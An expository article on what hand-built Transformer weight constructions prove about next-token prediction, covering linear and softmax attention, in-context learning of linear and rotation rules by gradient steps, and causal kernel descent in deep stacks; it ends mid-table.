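# What explicit Transformer constructions show about next-token prediction

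## Next-token prediction, attention and what a proof of expressivity says

A Transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of vectors into another sequence of the same length. The design dates from 2017, and most large language models use it to repeatedly predict the next element, or token, of a sequence from the earlier ones. The tokens so far form the prompt, and their number is the context length. In a causal Transformer, the output at each position depends only on that token and earlier ones, so a prediction cannot use the token being predicted.

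We can ask mathematically which sequences such a network could predict in principle. For several families of sequences, researchers have answered this by writing down the weights of a suitable network by hand. To judge their answers, we need to know something about what the network computes and exactly what the theorems prove.

### Symbols and vectors

In a language model, a token is a symbol from a finite vocabulary, such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build the vocabulary. The procedure finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often, replaces it with a new symbol, and repeats. For example, replacing "ab" with "d" turns "abcababc" into "dcddc", and then replacing "dc" with "e" gives "ede". On large collections of internet text, the procedure yields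 a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens.

For each prompt the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. That is enough to describe whole texts, because the probability of a sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_L)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

To write text, a program picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

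Symbols have no arithmetic, so the network's first step replaces each one by a vector. Theorists often start from there and let the tokens themselves be vectors of real numbers. Sander and Peyré (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, study sequences in which

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t).$$

The function $f$ is the rule of the sequence. The model now outputs one vector instead of a list of probabilities, and it succeeds if that vector lies close to $x_{t+1}$.

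A network could store a single $f$ in its weights, but here $f$ changes from one sequence to the next, and the model receives only the tokens. Take points on the unit circle. The sequence (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) makes a quarter turn anticlockwise at each step, so its next token is (0, −1). The sequence (1, 0), (0, −1), (−1, 0) makes a quarter turn clockwise at each step, so its next token is (0, 1). The two prompts differ only in the middle token, but they have opposite next tokens. A model that handles both must infer $f$ from the prompt while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning.

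Much of the earlier theory of in-context learning used prompts made of separate input–output pairs, often independent of one another. Here every token is the output of one step and the input of the next, so the network also has to match each input with its output.

### One causal attention layer

Attention is the part of a Transformer that moves information between positions. Let $e_1,\dots,e_t$ be the vectors that enter the layer. Three matrices turn each $e_s$ into a query $W_Qe_s$, a key $W_Ke_s$ and a value $W_Ve_s$. The layer then updates position $t$ by

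$$e_t\;\leftarrow\;e_t+\sum_{s=1}^{t}a_{t,s}\,W_Ve_s .$$

The sum stops at $t$, which makes the layer causal. The $e_t$ in front of it is the residual connection: the layer adds a correction to the old vector and does not replace it. The attention weight $a_{t,s}$ measures how well the query at $t$ matches the key at $s$. The proofs use three versions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{linear:}\quad & a_{t,s}=\langle W_Qe_t,\,W_Ke_s\rangle\\
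\text{exponential:}\quad & a_{t,s}=e^{\langle W_Qe_t,\,W_Ke_s\rangle}\\
\text{softmax:}\quad & a_{t,s}=\frac{e^{\langle W_Qe_t,\,W_Ke_s\rangle}}{\sum_{r=1}^{t}e^{\langle W_Qe_t,\,W_Ke_r\rangle}}
\end{aligned}$$

The layer recomputes the attention weights for every prompt, whereas the network's weights, including the entries of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, stay fixed after training.

Softmax attention is the standard kind. Practical models usually divide the inner product by the square root of the key dimension before applying the softmax. A construction can absorb this constant into $W_Q$. Practical models also run several attention sums, called heads, in parallel, followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The heads and the feed-forward network together form a layer, and depth is the number of layers applied in sequence.

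Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues introduced linear attention in *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) to make the computation grow in proportion to the sequence length rather than its square. Their version passes queries and keys through a feature map that keeps the similarities positive, and it still divides by their sum. The version above skips both steps and uses the inner product directly. "Linear" is a slight misnomer, since each term of the sum multiplies three token vectors together.

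For example, suppose the prompt is the anticlockwise sequence $x_1=(1,0)$, $x_2=(0,1)$, $x_3=(-1,0)$ and all three matrices are the identity. At position 3, the inner products of $x_3$ with $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are −1, 0 and 1.

| Attention | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Weight on $x_3$ | Total | Weighted sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (−2, 0) |
| Exponential | 0.368 | 1 | 2.718 | 4.086 | (−2.350, 1) |
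| Softmax | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 1 | (−0.575, 0.245) |

Linear attention can subtract a token's value or ignore it, because its weights can be negative or zero. Exponential attention gives every token a positive weight. For vectors of length one, each weight is at least $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$, so the sum of the weights keeps growing with the length of the prompt. Softmax attention takes a weighted average of the values, so the minus sign in any subtraction has to come from $W_V$ or from another head.

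None of the three sums is near the true next token (0, −1), and adding $x_3$ through the residual connection does not help. With identity matrices the layer mixes tokens by similarity, but nothing in it links a token to its successor. The usual cure is an augmented token, a vector that also holds the previous token. Now $W_K$ can pick out $x_{s-1}$ while $W_V$ picks out $x_s$ and places it in coordinates that start at zero. Linear attention at position 3 then computes

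$$\langle x_3,x_1\rangle x_2+\langle x_3,x_2\rangle x_3=-1\cdot(0,1)+0\cdot(-1,0)=(0,-1),$$

which is the right answer. (The first token has no predecessor, so its key is zero and it drops out.) The same matrices give (0, 1) on the clockwise prompt, which is right too. The result is exact only because $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand at right angles. For most other angles the sum comes out distorted, and removing the distortion takes more work.

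### What a construction proves

Expressivity is what a network can compute under some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find it. An explicit construction proves expressivity by specifying the weights, as in the tiny quarter-turn example. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects constructions for operations such as averaging all earlier tokens, fetching the previous token or looking up a given position, and shows how to chain them into algorithms. Other proofs show that suitable weights exist without specifying them.

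A sentence like "Transformers can predict sequences of this type" may carry any of four claims:

- Existence: some setting of the weights predicts these sequences well.
- Training: gradient descent, starting from random weights, finds such a setting.
- Generalisation: the trained network also works on sequences it did not meet in training.
- Fit: real data follow a rule of the assumed type.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats approximation, optimisation and generalisation as distinct branches of deep learning theory, each with its own assumptions. An explicit construction proves that a suitable Transformer exists, which is a question of approximation. It may suggest something about training or generalisation, but it does not prove claims about either.

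Training can fail to find a Transformer that computes a function even when one exists. The best-known case is PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A softmax Transformer with suitable information about positions can compute it. But according to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), training a Transformer to do so with high accuracy seems extremely difficult. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which Transformers failed to learn PARITY on strings of 2 to 50 symbols.

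One explanation is PARITY's sensitivity, since flipping any single bit of any string changes the answer. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for any sufficiently large input length, a Transformer with random initial weights almost surely has many strings on which no single flip changes the output. Functions without such strings, including PARITY, are therefore unlearnable for long enough inputs.

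If no setting of a Transformer's weights computes a function, no training procedure can make it do so. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) lists the lack of such weights as one reason, alongside overfitting, why a training run may fail. Impossibility proofs therefore apply to trained models that meet the proof's assumptions, but a proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them.

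Few papers address all four claims, but Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026) come close in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*. They prove that suitable Transformers exist for a broad class of continuous rules. They bound the error on new sequences from the training distribution for a network whose training loss is close to the lowest possible, but leave open how close ordinary gradient training gets to that loss. They also checked whether real sequences vary as smoothly as the theorem requires. Physical recordings such as weather data partly supported this assumption, but the input vectors of text did not.

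Sander and Peyré offer only an argument on this last point. They hold that $x_{t+1}=f(x_t)$ is closer to the data language models are trained on than independent input–output pairs are. That seems right, but the comparison is limited because the same opening words can continue in many ways, while a deterministic $f$ allows only one. They acknowledge this lack of randomness as a limitation.

### One network, or one for each length

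Suppose a theorem guarantees an error below $\varepsilon$ on prompts of every length $n$. Two quite different statements fit that description:

$$\exists\,T\;\;\forall n:\ \text{error}(T,n)<\varepsilon
\qquad\text{or}\qquad
\forall n\;\;\exists\,T_n:\ \text{error}(T_n,n)<\varepsilon .$$

The left-hand statement requires one network $T$ that handles all prompts, while the right-hand one allows a different network for each length, all of which must be supplied. Furuya and colleagues point out that most universality results fix the length before choosing the network, but theirs is of the left-hand type. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) treats an intermediate case, giving conditions under which a network $T_N$ is correct at every length up to $N$. If the parameters have fixed precision, the width of $T_N$ generally has to increase with $N$.

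The right-hand statement can carry almost no information. Strobl and colleagues give the standard example, from the theory of logic circuits. The task is to accept strings that consist only of ones and whose lengths belong to a chosen set. The set can be arbitrary, even one that no computer program can determine. Each accepted length gets a circuit that checks that all inputs are ones, and every other length gets a circuit that always outputs zero. Each circuit is trivial, but together they are always correct because the choice of circuit for each length already encodes the answer. Choosing a separate Transformer for each length can encode the answers in the same way.

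Theorists close this loophole by requiring uniformity, which means that a single program must be able to generate all the networks. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) and *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) both use a definition in which a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, must be able to write out the network for length $n$ using memory that grows only like $\log n$.

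In practice, language models use a single network with one set of parameters for all prompt lengths. Baptista and colleagues observe that with separate parameters for each length, engineers would struggle to find enough independent data and would have to store many models. Attention makes it easy to share parameters, since a longer prompt adds terms to the sum without changing the matrices.

Dependence on length can also enter through depth. Sander and Peyré apply one and the same layer $n$ times, each pass carrying out a step of an iterative method they call causal kernel descent. Writing $M^n(x_{1:t})$ for the prediction after $n$ layers, they prove that

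$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\,\lim_{n\to\infty}\bigl(M^n(x_{1:t})-x_{t+1}\bigr)=0 .$$

Depth goes to infinity first, with the prompt held fixed, and only then does the prompt length grow. Swapping the two limits would require a further proof. For example, an error of $t/(t+n)$, where $t$ is the prompt length and $n$ is the number of layers, vanishes as layers are added for a fixed prompt, but approaches 1 as the prompt grows at a fixed depth.

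For linear and exponential attention, Sander and Peyré show that $n\ge t$ layers give the same prediction as infinitely many. Their guarantee for a prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore uses 1,000 layers. For softmax attention, they only conjecture that depth and prompt length can go to infinity together, with depth growing faster. The matrices are the same throughout, which rules out the trick with the circuits, but the theorem does not give one finite-depth network for all prompts.

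### Rules with a longer memory

A rule that looks only at the last token may seem too narrow to matter. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, the number 1 is followed once by 1 and once by 2, so no function of the last number alone can generate it. The remedy is to stack recent tokens into one vector. With $y_t=(x_t,x_{t-1})$, the Fibonacci rule becomes

$$y_{t+1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}y_t ,$$

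which takes (5, 3) to (8, 5). The top row computes the new number and the bottom row moves the old one down a place.

The same step works for any finite memory. If $x_{t+1}=g(x_t,\dots,x_{t-\tau})$, then $y_t=(x_t,\dots,x_{t-\tau})$ contains all the inputs to $g$, and $y_{t+1}=f(y_t)$ for a function $f$ that computes the new token, shifts the others along and discards the oldest. Sander and Peyré use this to justify focusing on first-order rules.

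The reduction has drawbacks. It increases the dimension from $d$ for $x_t$ to $(\tau+1)d$ for $y_t$. The stacked rule may also lack a property that a theorem relies on. For example, Sander and Peyré's result for linear rules assumes a matrix that preserves the length of every vector, and the Fibonacci matrix does not. Stacking also doesn't help when the next token can depend on one arbitrarily far back. If a certain marker is always followed by the first token of the sequence, no fixed window is wide enough.

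Sander and Peyré prove their theorem for length-preserving linear rules and for periodic sequences. They describe why causal Transformers excel at autoregressive prediction in general as an open question. Other researchers have given proofs for noisy systems, random symbols and long computations, but have not settled that question. The narrowest case is a linear rule with a single layer of linear attention.

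## Linear rules learned by one linear attention layer

Suppose that every sequence follows a linear rule $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$, where the $d\times d$ matrix $W$ changes from one sequence to the next. A standard way to predict from the prompt $x_1,\dots,x_t$ is to look for a matrix $\Phi$ that makes the squared error over the observed transitions small,

$$L_t(\Phi)=\frac12\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\|x_{s+1}-\Phi x_s\|^2,$$

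and then to output $\Phi x_t$. Gradient descent lowers this error by starting from a guess $\Phi_0$ and repeatedly moving it in the direction in which the error falls fastest. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, showed that one layer of causal linear attention can carry out one such step.

### A gradient step written as attention

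A step of size $\eta$ turns the guess $\Phi_0$ into

$$\Phi_1=\Phi_0+\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}(x_{s+1}-\Phi_0x_s)\,x_s^\top .$$

Applied to the current token, the new guess predicts

$$\Phi_1x_t=\Phi_0x_t+\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\langle x_s,x_t\rangle\,(x_{s+1}-\Phi_0x_s).$$

This already has the form of a linear attention layer. The inner products are the attention weights, the errors of the first guess are the values, and the residual connection supplies $\Phi_0x_t$. To get the right vectors into the right places, Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues uses tokens with three blocks,

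$$e_t=(\Phi_0x_t,\;x_t,\;x_{t-1}),\qquad t\ge 2,$$

which hold the first guess at the next token, the current state and the previous state. One choice of matrices that fits the proposition is

$$W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&I&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
W_K=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&I\end{pmatrix},\quad
W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&\eta I&-\eta\Phi_0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The query at position $t$ is then $x_t$, the key at position $s$ is $x_{s-1}$, and the value at $s$ is $\eta(x_s-\Phi_0x_{s-1})$, written into the first block. After the layer, the first block holds $\Phi_1x_t$ and the other two are unchanged. Because the attention sum stops at $t$, the same weights perform this computation at every position in parallel, using only the transitions up to that position.

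The quarter-turn example in the previous section used this construction with $\Phi_0=0$ and $\eta=1$. The proposition takes the three-block tokens as given, but Sander, Giryes and colleagues proved in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) that an earlier softmax layer can build them to any accuracy.

### Rotation by 60 degrees

Let $W$ rotate the plane by 60 degrees and let $x_1=(1,0)$. The states visit the corners of a regular hexagon, and after six transitions the sequence is back at $x_7=(1,0)$. With $\Phi_0=0$, the layer weights each successor by how well its predecessor matches $x_7$:

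| $s$ | $x_s$ | Weight $\langle x_s,x_7\rangle$ | Successor $x_{s+1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0.866) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.866) | −0.5 | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −1 | (−0.5, −0.866) |
| 5 | (−0.5, −0.866) | −0.5 | (0.5, −0.866) |
| 6 | (0.5, −0.866) | 0.5 | (1, 0) |

The weighted sum of the successors is (1.5, 2.598). Multiplying it by a step size of 1/3 gives (0.5, 0.866), which is exactly the next token.

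To see why, substitute $x_{s+1}=Wx_s$ into the formula for $\Phi_1$. Starting from zero, one step gives

$$\Phi_1=\eta\,W S,\qquad S=\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}x_sx_s^\top .$$

The matrix $S$ describes how the states are spread across directions. For the six corners of the hexagon, the squares of the first coordinates sum to 3, as do the squares of the second coordinates, and the cross terms sum to zero. So $S=3I$, and a step of size 1/3 recovers $W$ exactly.

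The same weights also work for rotations by 120, 240 and 300 degrees. Six transitions at 120 degrees visit three evenly spaced points twice each, which again gives $S=3I$. The layer can therefore predict correctly under four different rules, using only the prompt to distinguish them. But at 180 degrees the states alternate between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which lie on one axis, so $S$ has diagonal entries 6 and 0 and the prediction is twice as long as it should be.

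So the step succeeds when the spread of the states does not depend on $W$. An exact least-squares fit would multiply by $S^{-1}$, computed from the prompt. One gradient step instead multiplies by the number $\eta$, which is part of the weights and must be chosen correctly before the prompt arrives. If $S$ were always the same matrix, even one with unequal spread in different directions, the query and key matrices could store its inverse, and the step would be called preconditioned gradient descent. If $S$ varies with $W$, no stored matrix is right for every sequence.

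For plane rotations the spread does even out eventually. With $n$ transitions at angle $\theta$ and a step of size $2/n$, the prediction misses a token of length one by exactly

$$\frac{|\sin n\theta|}{n\,|\sin\theta|}.$$

This error goes to zero as $n$ grows, unless $\theta$ is a multiple of 180 degrees, but it can shrink slowly. At one degree per step, 90 transitions cover only a quarter of the circle, and the error is still 0.64.

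The right step size also shrinks as the prompt grows. Twelve transitions around the hexagon give $S=6I$, which requires a step of 1/6, so the layer with $\eta=1/3$ would predict a token twice as long as the correct one. Unless it corrects for length, the construction needs different weights for different prompt lengths.

### The best single layer for commuting rules

Proposition 1 shows that one layer *can* take a gradient step, but it does not establish whether other weights would predict better. Sander and colleagues answered this for rules whose matrices commute with one another and are unitary, meaning that they preserve the length of complex vectors. Such matrices share a set of axes, so in suitable coordinates each $W$ multiplies coordinate $i$ by a complex number $\lambda_i$ of absolute value one. In real coordinates, the planes of rotation are the same for all sequences and only the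 angles differ.

Every sequence in their model starts from the vector of ones, and the first block of each token is zero. They also require each block of the attention matrices to be a multiple of the identity. Within this family, the weights with the lowest average prediction error carry out one gradient step from zero. If training uses prompts of lengths 2 to $T_{\max}$, the best step size is

$$\eta^*=\frac{\sum_{T=2}^{T_{\max}}T}{\sum_{T=2}^{T_{\max}}\bigl(T^2+(d-1)T\bigr)}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{2T_{\max}}$$

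for large $T_{\max}$.

The factor of 3/2 arises because the layer must use one step size for all prompt lengths, while the right step for a prompt of length $T$ is about $1/T$. The optimal step size is therefore a compromise. At $T=T_{\max}$ the prediction is about 1.5 times as large as it should be, at two thirds of that length it is about right, and at one third it is only about half as large as it should be. Although the theorem identifies the best layer of this type, that layer's squared error, averaged over lengths, is still about a quarter of what a layer that always outputs zero would get.

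Sander and colleagues also tested whether a linear rule is a reasonable model of text. They took *Moby-Dick*, turned its words into the input vectors of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and fitted a linear rule to each run of five tokens. Shuffling the tokens made runs with a noticeable fitting error four times as common. I think this is only weak evidence that a linear rule models text well.

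The vectors have over a thousand dimensions, so some matrix almost always fits the four transitions in a run. The main exception is a run in which the same token occurs twice with different successors. The test therefore mostly counts such repeats and provides little evidence about whether language is close to linear.

### Reading off the angle without augmented tokens

If the tokens are just the states $x_t$, no key can hold the preceding state, so the layer can no longer perform the gradient step. Sander and colleagues found that a different solution replaces it. They gave the layer several heads and a trainable positional encoding, here a table of numbers that multiply the attention weights according to position. They also dropped the residual connection and took the query from the second-to-last token. Practical models do not do this, but this layer could not reach zero error with the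 usual query.

For planar rotations of vectors of length one, the solution fits on one line:

$$x_{T+1}=2\langle x_T,x_{T-1}\rangle\,x_T-\langle x_{T-1},x_{T-1}\rangle\,x_{T-1}.$$

The positional encoding puts a factor of 2 on the last token, −1 on the one before it and 0 on all others. The first inner product is $\cos\theta$ and the second is 1, so the layer applies $2\cos\theta\,R_\theta-I$ to the second-to-last token, where $R_\theta$ is the rotation by $\theta$. By a trigonometric identity, this matrix equals $R_{2\theta}$, which rotates the second-to-last token to the next one. In the hexagon, $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0.5,0.866)$ have inner product 0.5, so the layer outputs $x_2-x_1=(-0.5,0.866)$, which is $x_3$.

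This needs two tokens, whereas the gradient step needed seven, and it has no step size to adjust. But it requires knowing the length of the vectors. If every token vector were twice as long, the inner products would be four times as large, so the layer would output four times the right token.

In $d$ dimensions, $d/2$ heads are enough for rotations, one for each plane. When the $\lambda_i$ are independent complex numbers, zero error requires at least $d$ heads. In the simplest such solution, each head handles one coordinate by computing $\lambda_i$ from the last two tokens and multiplying the last token by it. Sander and colleagues call the heads orthogonal because any mixing between coordinates has to cancel. These results assume that the attention matrices are diagonal in the coordinates that the rules share.

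They could not prove in general that training the heads and the positional encoding together reaches such a solution, though it did in their experiments with ten dimensions. They also found that training stops elsewhere when all the rotation angles are small. Neighbouring tokens are then nearly alike, and many positional encodings predict almost equally well. The exact optimum still uses only the last token, but gradient descent, stopped once the error was small, gave encodings spread smoothly over recent positions. These somewhat resemble the cosine encodings used in practice.

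### When training finds the gradient step

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, studied the training process. They kept the commuting unitary rules and the augmented tokens but let the first token $x_1$ be random. They also divided the attention sum by $t-1$, which removes the length problem. They modelled training as gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the error averaged over all possible sequences.

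Their network starts with $a_0I$ in the block of $W_K^\top W_Q$ that the construction uses, $b_0I$ in the corresponding block of $W_V$, and zeros elsewhere. These weights already have the form of a gradient step, so training mainly has to preserve that form and find the right step size. The form is preserved if certain higher moments of $x_1$ are finite and any product of powers of its coordinates averages to zero whenever some coordinate appears only to the first power. Independent coordinates with mean zero, such as Gaussian ones, satisfy this. Zheng and colleagues prove that $a$ and $b$ then converge to values with a fixed product, and that the trained layer takes one gradient step from zero with step size $ab/(t-1)$.

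Yet for Gaussian starts this layer predicts badly. On a long prompt the cross terms in $S$ average out, and coordinate $j$ of the prediction is the true value multiplied by $ab\,x_{1j}^2$. The factor depends on where the sequence happened to start, so no choice of $ab$ makes it equal to one every time. Sequences with large starting values dominate the squared error, which pushes the step size down to

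$$ab=\frac{\mathbb E[x_{1j}^4]}{\mathbb E[x_{1j}^6]}=\frac{1}{5\sigma^2}$$

for long training sequences, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each coordinate. Since $x_{1j}^2$ is $\sigma^2$ on average, the prediction is on average only one fifth of the true value.

To recover the rule, the layer must meet a stronger condition, that $ab\,S/(t-1)$ leaves the current token unchanged in the limit of long prompts. Zheng and colleagues prove that, given their first condition, this one is necessary and sufficient. Their example is a first token with a single nonzero coordinate, equal to $c$ or $-c$. The spread along that coordinate is then always $c^2$, and training gives $ab=1/c^2$. The result is fairly limited, because such a sequence reveals only one of the $d$ numbers in $W$ and the layer only has to predict that one coordinate.

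Sander and colleagues started every sequence from the vector of ones. Every coordinate of this vector has size one, so a plain gradient step would recover almost every rule as the training sequences and prompts grow. But this start violates the symmetry condition, and training moves away from the plain step unless one keeps the off-diagonal entries fixed.

| First token | Training ends at a plain gradient step | A plain step predicts correctly on long prompts |
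|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Yes | No |
| One nonzero coordinate, $\pm c$ | Yes | Yes |
| All ones | Only with off-diagonal entries blocked | Yes, for almost every $W$ |

In simulations with the all-ones start, the trained matrices were dense with a strong diagonal, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a preconditioned step. They repeated the Gaussian and single-coordinate experiments from random initial weights. The matrices stayed diagonal, though with unequal diagonal entries, and prediction quality did not change in either experiment. So the special starting weights seem to matter more for the proof than for the outcome.

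### Matrices that do not commute, and softmax

When the matrices do not commute, the planes of rotation change from sequence to sequence. For a typical length-preserving $W$, the spread $S$ lines up with these planes, and its size in each plane depends on how much of $x_1$ lies there. A single step therefore stretches some parts of the prediction and shrinks others, in directions that vary by sequence, so the weights cannot be set for them in advance. Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear layers on such random matrices, with noise added. The trained layers almost exactly matched one gradient step with a tuned step size and first guess, but predicted much less accurately than a least-squares fit.

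*On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers* (Vladarean, Zhang and Sra, 2026) proves an optimality result that does not need commuting matrices. In its model the state is hidden, and the prompt contains one noisy number $y_t$ per step. If the layer predicts each number from the one before, its best weights again carry out one gradient step from zero. However, the regression here has a single unknown, the $w$ in $y_{t+1}\approx wy_t$, so the layer never estimates the matrix.

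Longer windows can capture more of the hidden state. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports that a Transformer given partial measurements of a system that vibrates at two frequencies identified both once it had four consecutive observations. Vladarean and colleagues have no proof of the optimum for windows of two or more, but their trained weights followed a checkerboard pattern and computed something closer to two steps of the conjugate gradient method, a faster method related to gradient descent.

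Noise also limits how well linear attention can predict. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) proves that linear attention cannot beat the best linear predictor on autoregressive processes. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) studies how much depth helps when noise disturbs every step.

The results for softmax attention are less complete. Sander and colleagues could not find a natural formula for the optimum even in one dimension, and in their experiments with commuting matrices, softmax prevented the layer from learning the rule. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves that a softmax layer trained on long prompts behaves much like a linear one, but the theorem is about regression on separate input–output pairs, so it does not directly cover sequences.

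The hexagon example suggests why softmax and linear attention can agree. Softmax attention over the same six transitions gives 0.447 times the correct next token, because the states lie symmetrically around the query. Multiplying the values by 2.24 makes the prediction exact. As with the linear layer, this works only because the spread is known in advance.

The most direct remedy is to compute the missing inverse from the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues designed a "mesa-layer" that does this by updating a slightly regularised $S^{-1}$ with each new token. Their version was slow to train because it could not process the positions of a sequence in parallel. *MesaNet* (2025) introduced a parallel version and used it in language models with up to a billion parameters. Because the mesa-layer is a new kind of layer, these results don't show what ordinary attention can do.

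Ordinary linear attention can instead repeat the gradient step. In *Test-Time Forecasting*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) apply one linear attention layer in a loop, and each pass takes another step on the same least-squares problem. More passes gave more accurate forecasts on eight-dimensional linear systems not used in training. In their formula, though, every position attends to the whole prompt, including later tokens, which a causal model cannot do. Von Oswald and colleagues note that simply stacking causal layers from Proposition 1 gives a biased algorithm, which they expect to be slower than true gradient descent.

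## Rotations predicted by a deep stack of linear attention layers

One gradient step recovers a rotation only if the step size suits the way the prompt covers the space. Adding layers allows more steps, but in a causal stack the steps after the first are not true gradient steps. Sander and Peyré prove that, for tokens of length one, this biased iteration still predicts correctly on long prompts for every rule $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$ in which $W$ is orthogonal, which means that it preserves the length of every vector. Such a matrix rotates some planes and may also flip or fix some axes.

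### Copying the previous token

The construction starts from the bare tokens, so a first layer has to place each one next to its predecessor. This layer uses softmax attention with two heads, which ignore the contents of the tokens and compare only their positions. Position $s$ carries the number

$$p_s=(-1)^s\,c\,s,$$

where $c$ is a large constant, and an extra token $x_0=0$ marks the beginning of the sequence. The first head gives position $s$ the score $-p_sp_t=(-1)^{t-s+1}c^2st$. The alternating sign penalises every second position, starting with $t$ itself, and the growing size favours the most recent of the others, which is $t-1$. The second head uses $p_sp_t$, which is largest at $s=t$.

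At position 3 with $c=1$, the first head's scores for positions 0 to 3 are 0, −3, 6 and −9, and the softmax puts 99.7% of the weight on position 2. With $c=2$ the scores are four times as large, and the total weight on the other positions falls to about $4\times10^{-11}$. The copy becomes exact only as $c$ goes to infinity. But the highest score exceeds the next highest by at least $c^2$ at every position, so a single large $c$ works for prompts of any length.

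A feed-forward network then arranges the pieces into the augmented token

$$e_t=(x_{t-1},\,0,\,x_t,\,1,\,x_t,\,u_t)\quad\text{for } t\ge2,\qquad e_1=(0,\,1,\,x_1,\,1,\,0,\,u_1).$$

The last block, $u_t$, starts at zero and will hold the prediction of $x_{t+1}$. The single numbers and the second copy of $x_t$ matter only for exponential and softmax attention. With linear attention, the blocks $x_{t-1}$, $x_t$ and $u_t$ are enough.

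### Gradient descent under a causal mask

Let $\Phi_k$ be the matrix after $k$ steps of gradient descent on the squared error over a prompt of $T$ tokens, and let $u_s^k=\Phi_kx_s$ be its prediction at position $s$. Multiplying the gradient step by $x_t$ gives an update for the predictions alone:

$$u_t^{k+1}=u_t^k-\eta\sum_{s=1}^{T-1}\langle x_t,x_s\rangle\,(u_s^k-x_{s+1}).$$

The matrix no longer appears, which suits a network that stores a vector at each position. But the sum runs over the whole prompt, so the update at position 2 uses later tokens.

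Under causal attention, the last position can still attend to the whole prompt, and only it has to predict something new. It can compute its first step because the initial guess $\Phi_0$ is part of the weights. Its second step, however, requires the predictions $\Phi_1x_s$ at all earlier positions $s$. These depend on $\Phi_1$, which depends on every transition in the prompt, and a causal layer cannot give position $s$ information about later transitions.

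Sander and Peyré therefore stop the sum at $t$:

$$u_t^{k+1}=u_t^k-\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}\langle x_t,x_s\rangle\,(u_s^k-\mathbf 1_{s<t}\,x_{s+1}).$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1_{s<t}$ equals one for $s<t$ and zero for $s=t$, where the next token is still unknown. This is one step of causal kernel descent. The kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two tokens, is the inner product here.

One layer with two linear attention heads carries out one such update:

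| Head | Query at $t$ | Key at $s$ | Value at $s$ | Contribution to $u_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_t$ | $x_s$ | $-\eta u_s$ | $-\eta\sum_{s\le t}\langle x_t,x_s\rangle u_s$ |
| 2 | $x_t$ | $x_{s-1}$ | $\eta x_s$ | $+\eta\sum_{s<t}\langle x_t,x_s\rangle x_{s+1}$ |

Head 2 adds up the observed successors, each weighted by how well its predecessor matches the current token. Head 1 subtracts what the stack has already predicted, so the update depends only on the prediction errors. In the first layer all predictions are zero, so head 1 contributes nothing and the result is the single gradient step from $\Phi_0=0$. Every later layer uses the same matrices, which do not depend on $W$ or the prompt length.

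### Why the iteration stops after t layers

The term $s=t$ looks like a flaw, because it pulls the current prediction towards zero. With tokens of length one and $\eta=1$, it removes the old prediction entirely, leaving

$$u_t^{k+1}=\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\langle x_t,x_s\rangle\,(x_{s+1}-u_s^k).$$

The new prediction at $t$ now depends only on predictions at earlier positions. The sum at position 1 is empty, so the prediction there is zero after the first layer and stays zero. The prediction at position 2 depends only on the one at position 1, so it reaches its final value after the second layer. By the same reasoning, the prediction at position $t$ reaches its final value after at most $t$ layers from any starting point. If the predictions start at zero, position 1 already has its final value, so position $t$ needs at most $t-1$ layers.

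The same argument can be written in matrix form. Let $A$ be the $t\times t$ lower triangular matrix with entries $\langle x_t,x_s\rangle$ for $s\le t$. Each layer multiplies the distance to the final predictions by $I-\eta A$. For $\eta=1$, this matrix is zero on and above the diagonal, so its $t$-th power is zero and $t$ layers reach the final predictions exactly. For any other step size between 0 and 2, the distance shrinks exponentially with depth but generally never reaches zero.

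For the rotation by 60 degrees that starts at $(1,0)$, the first four positions go through these values:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
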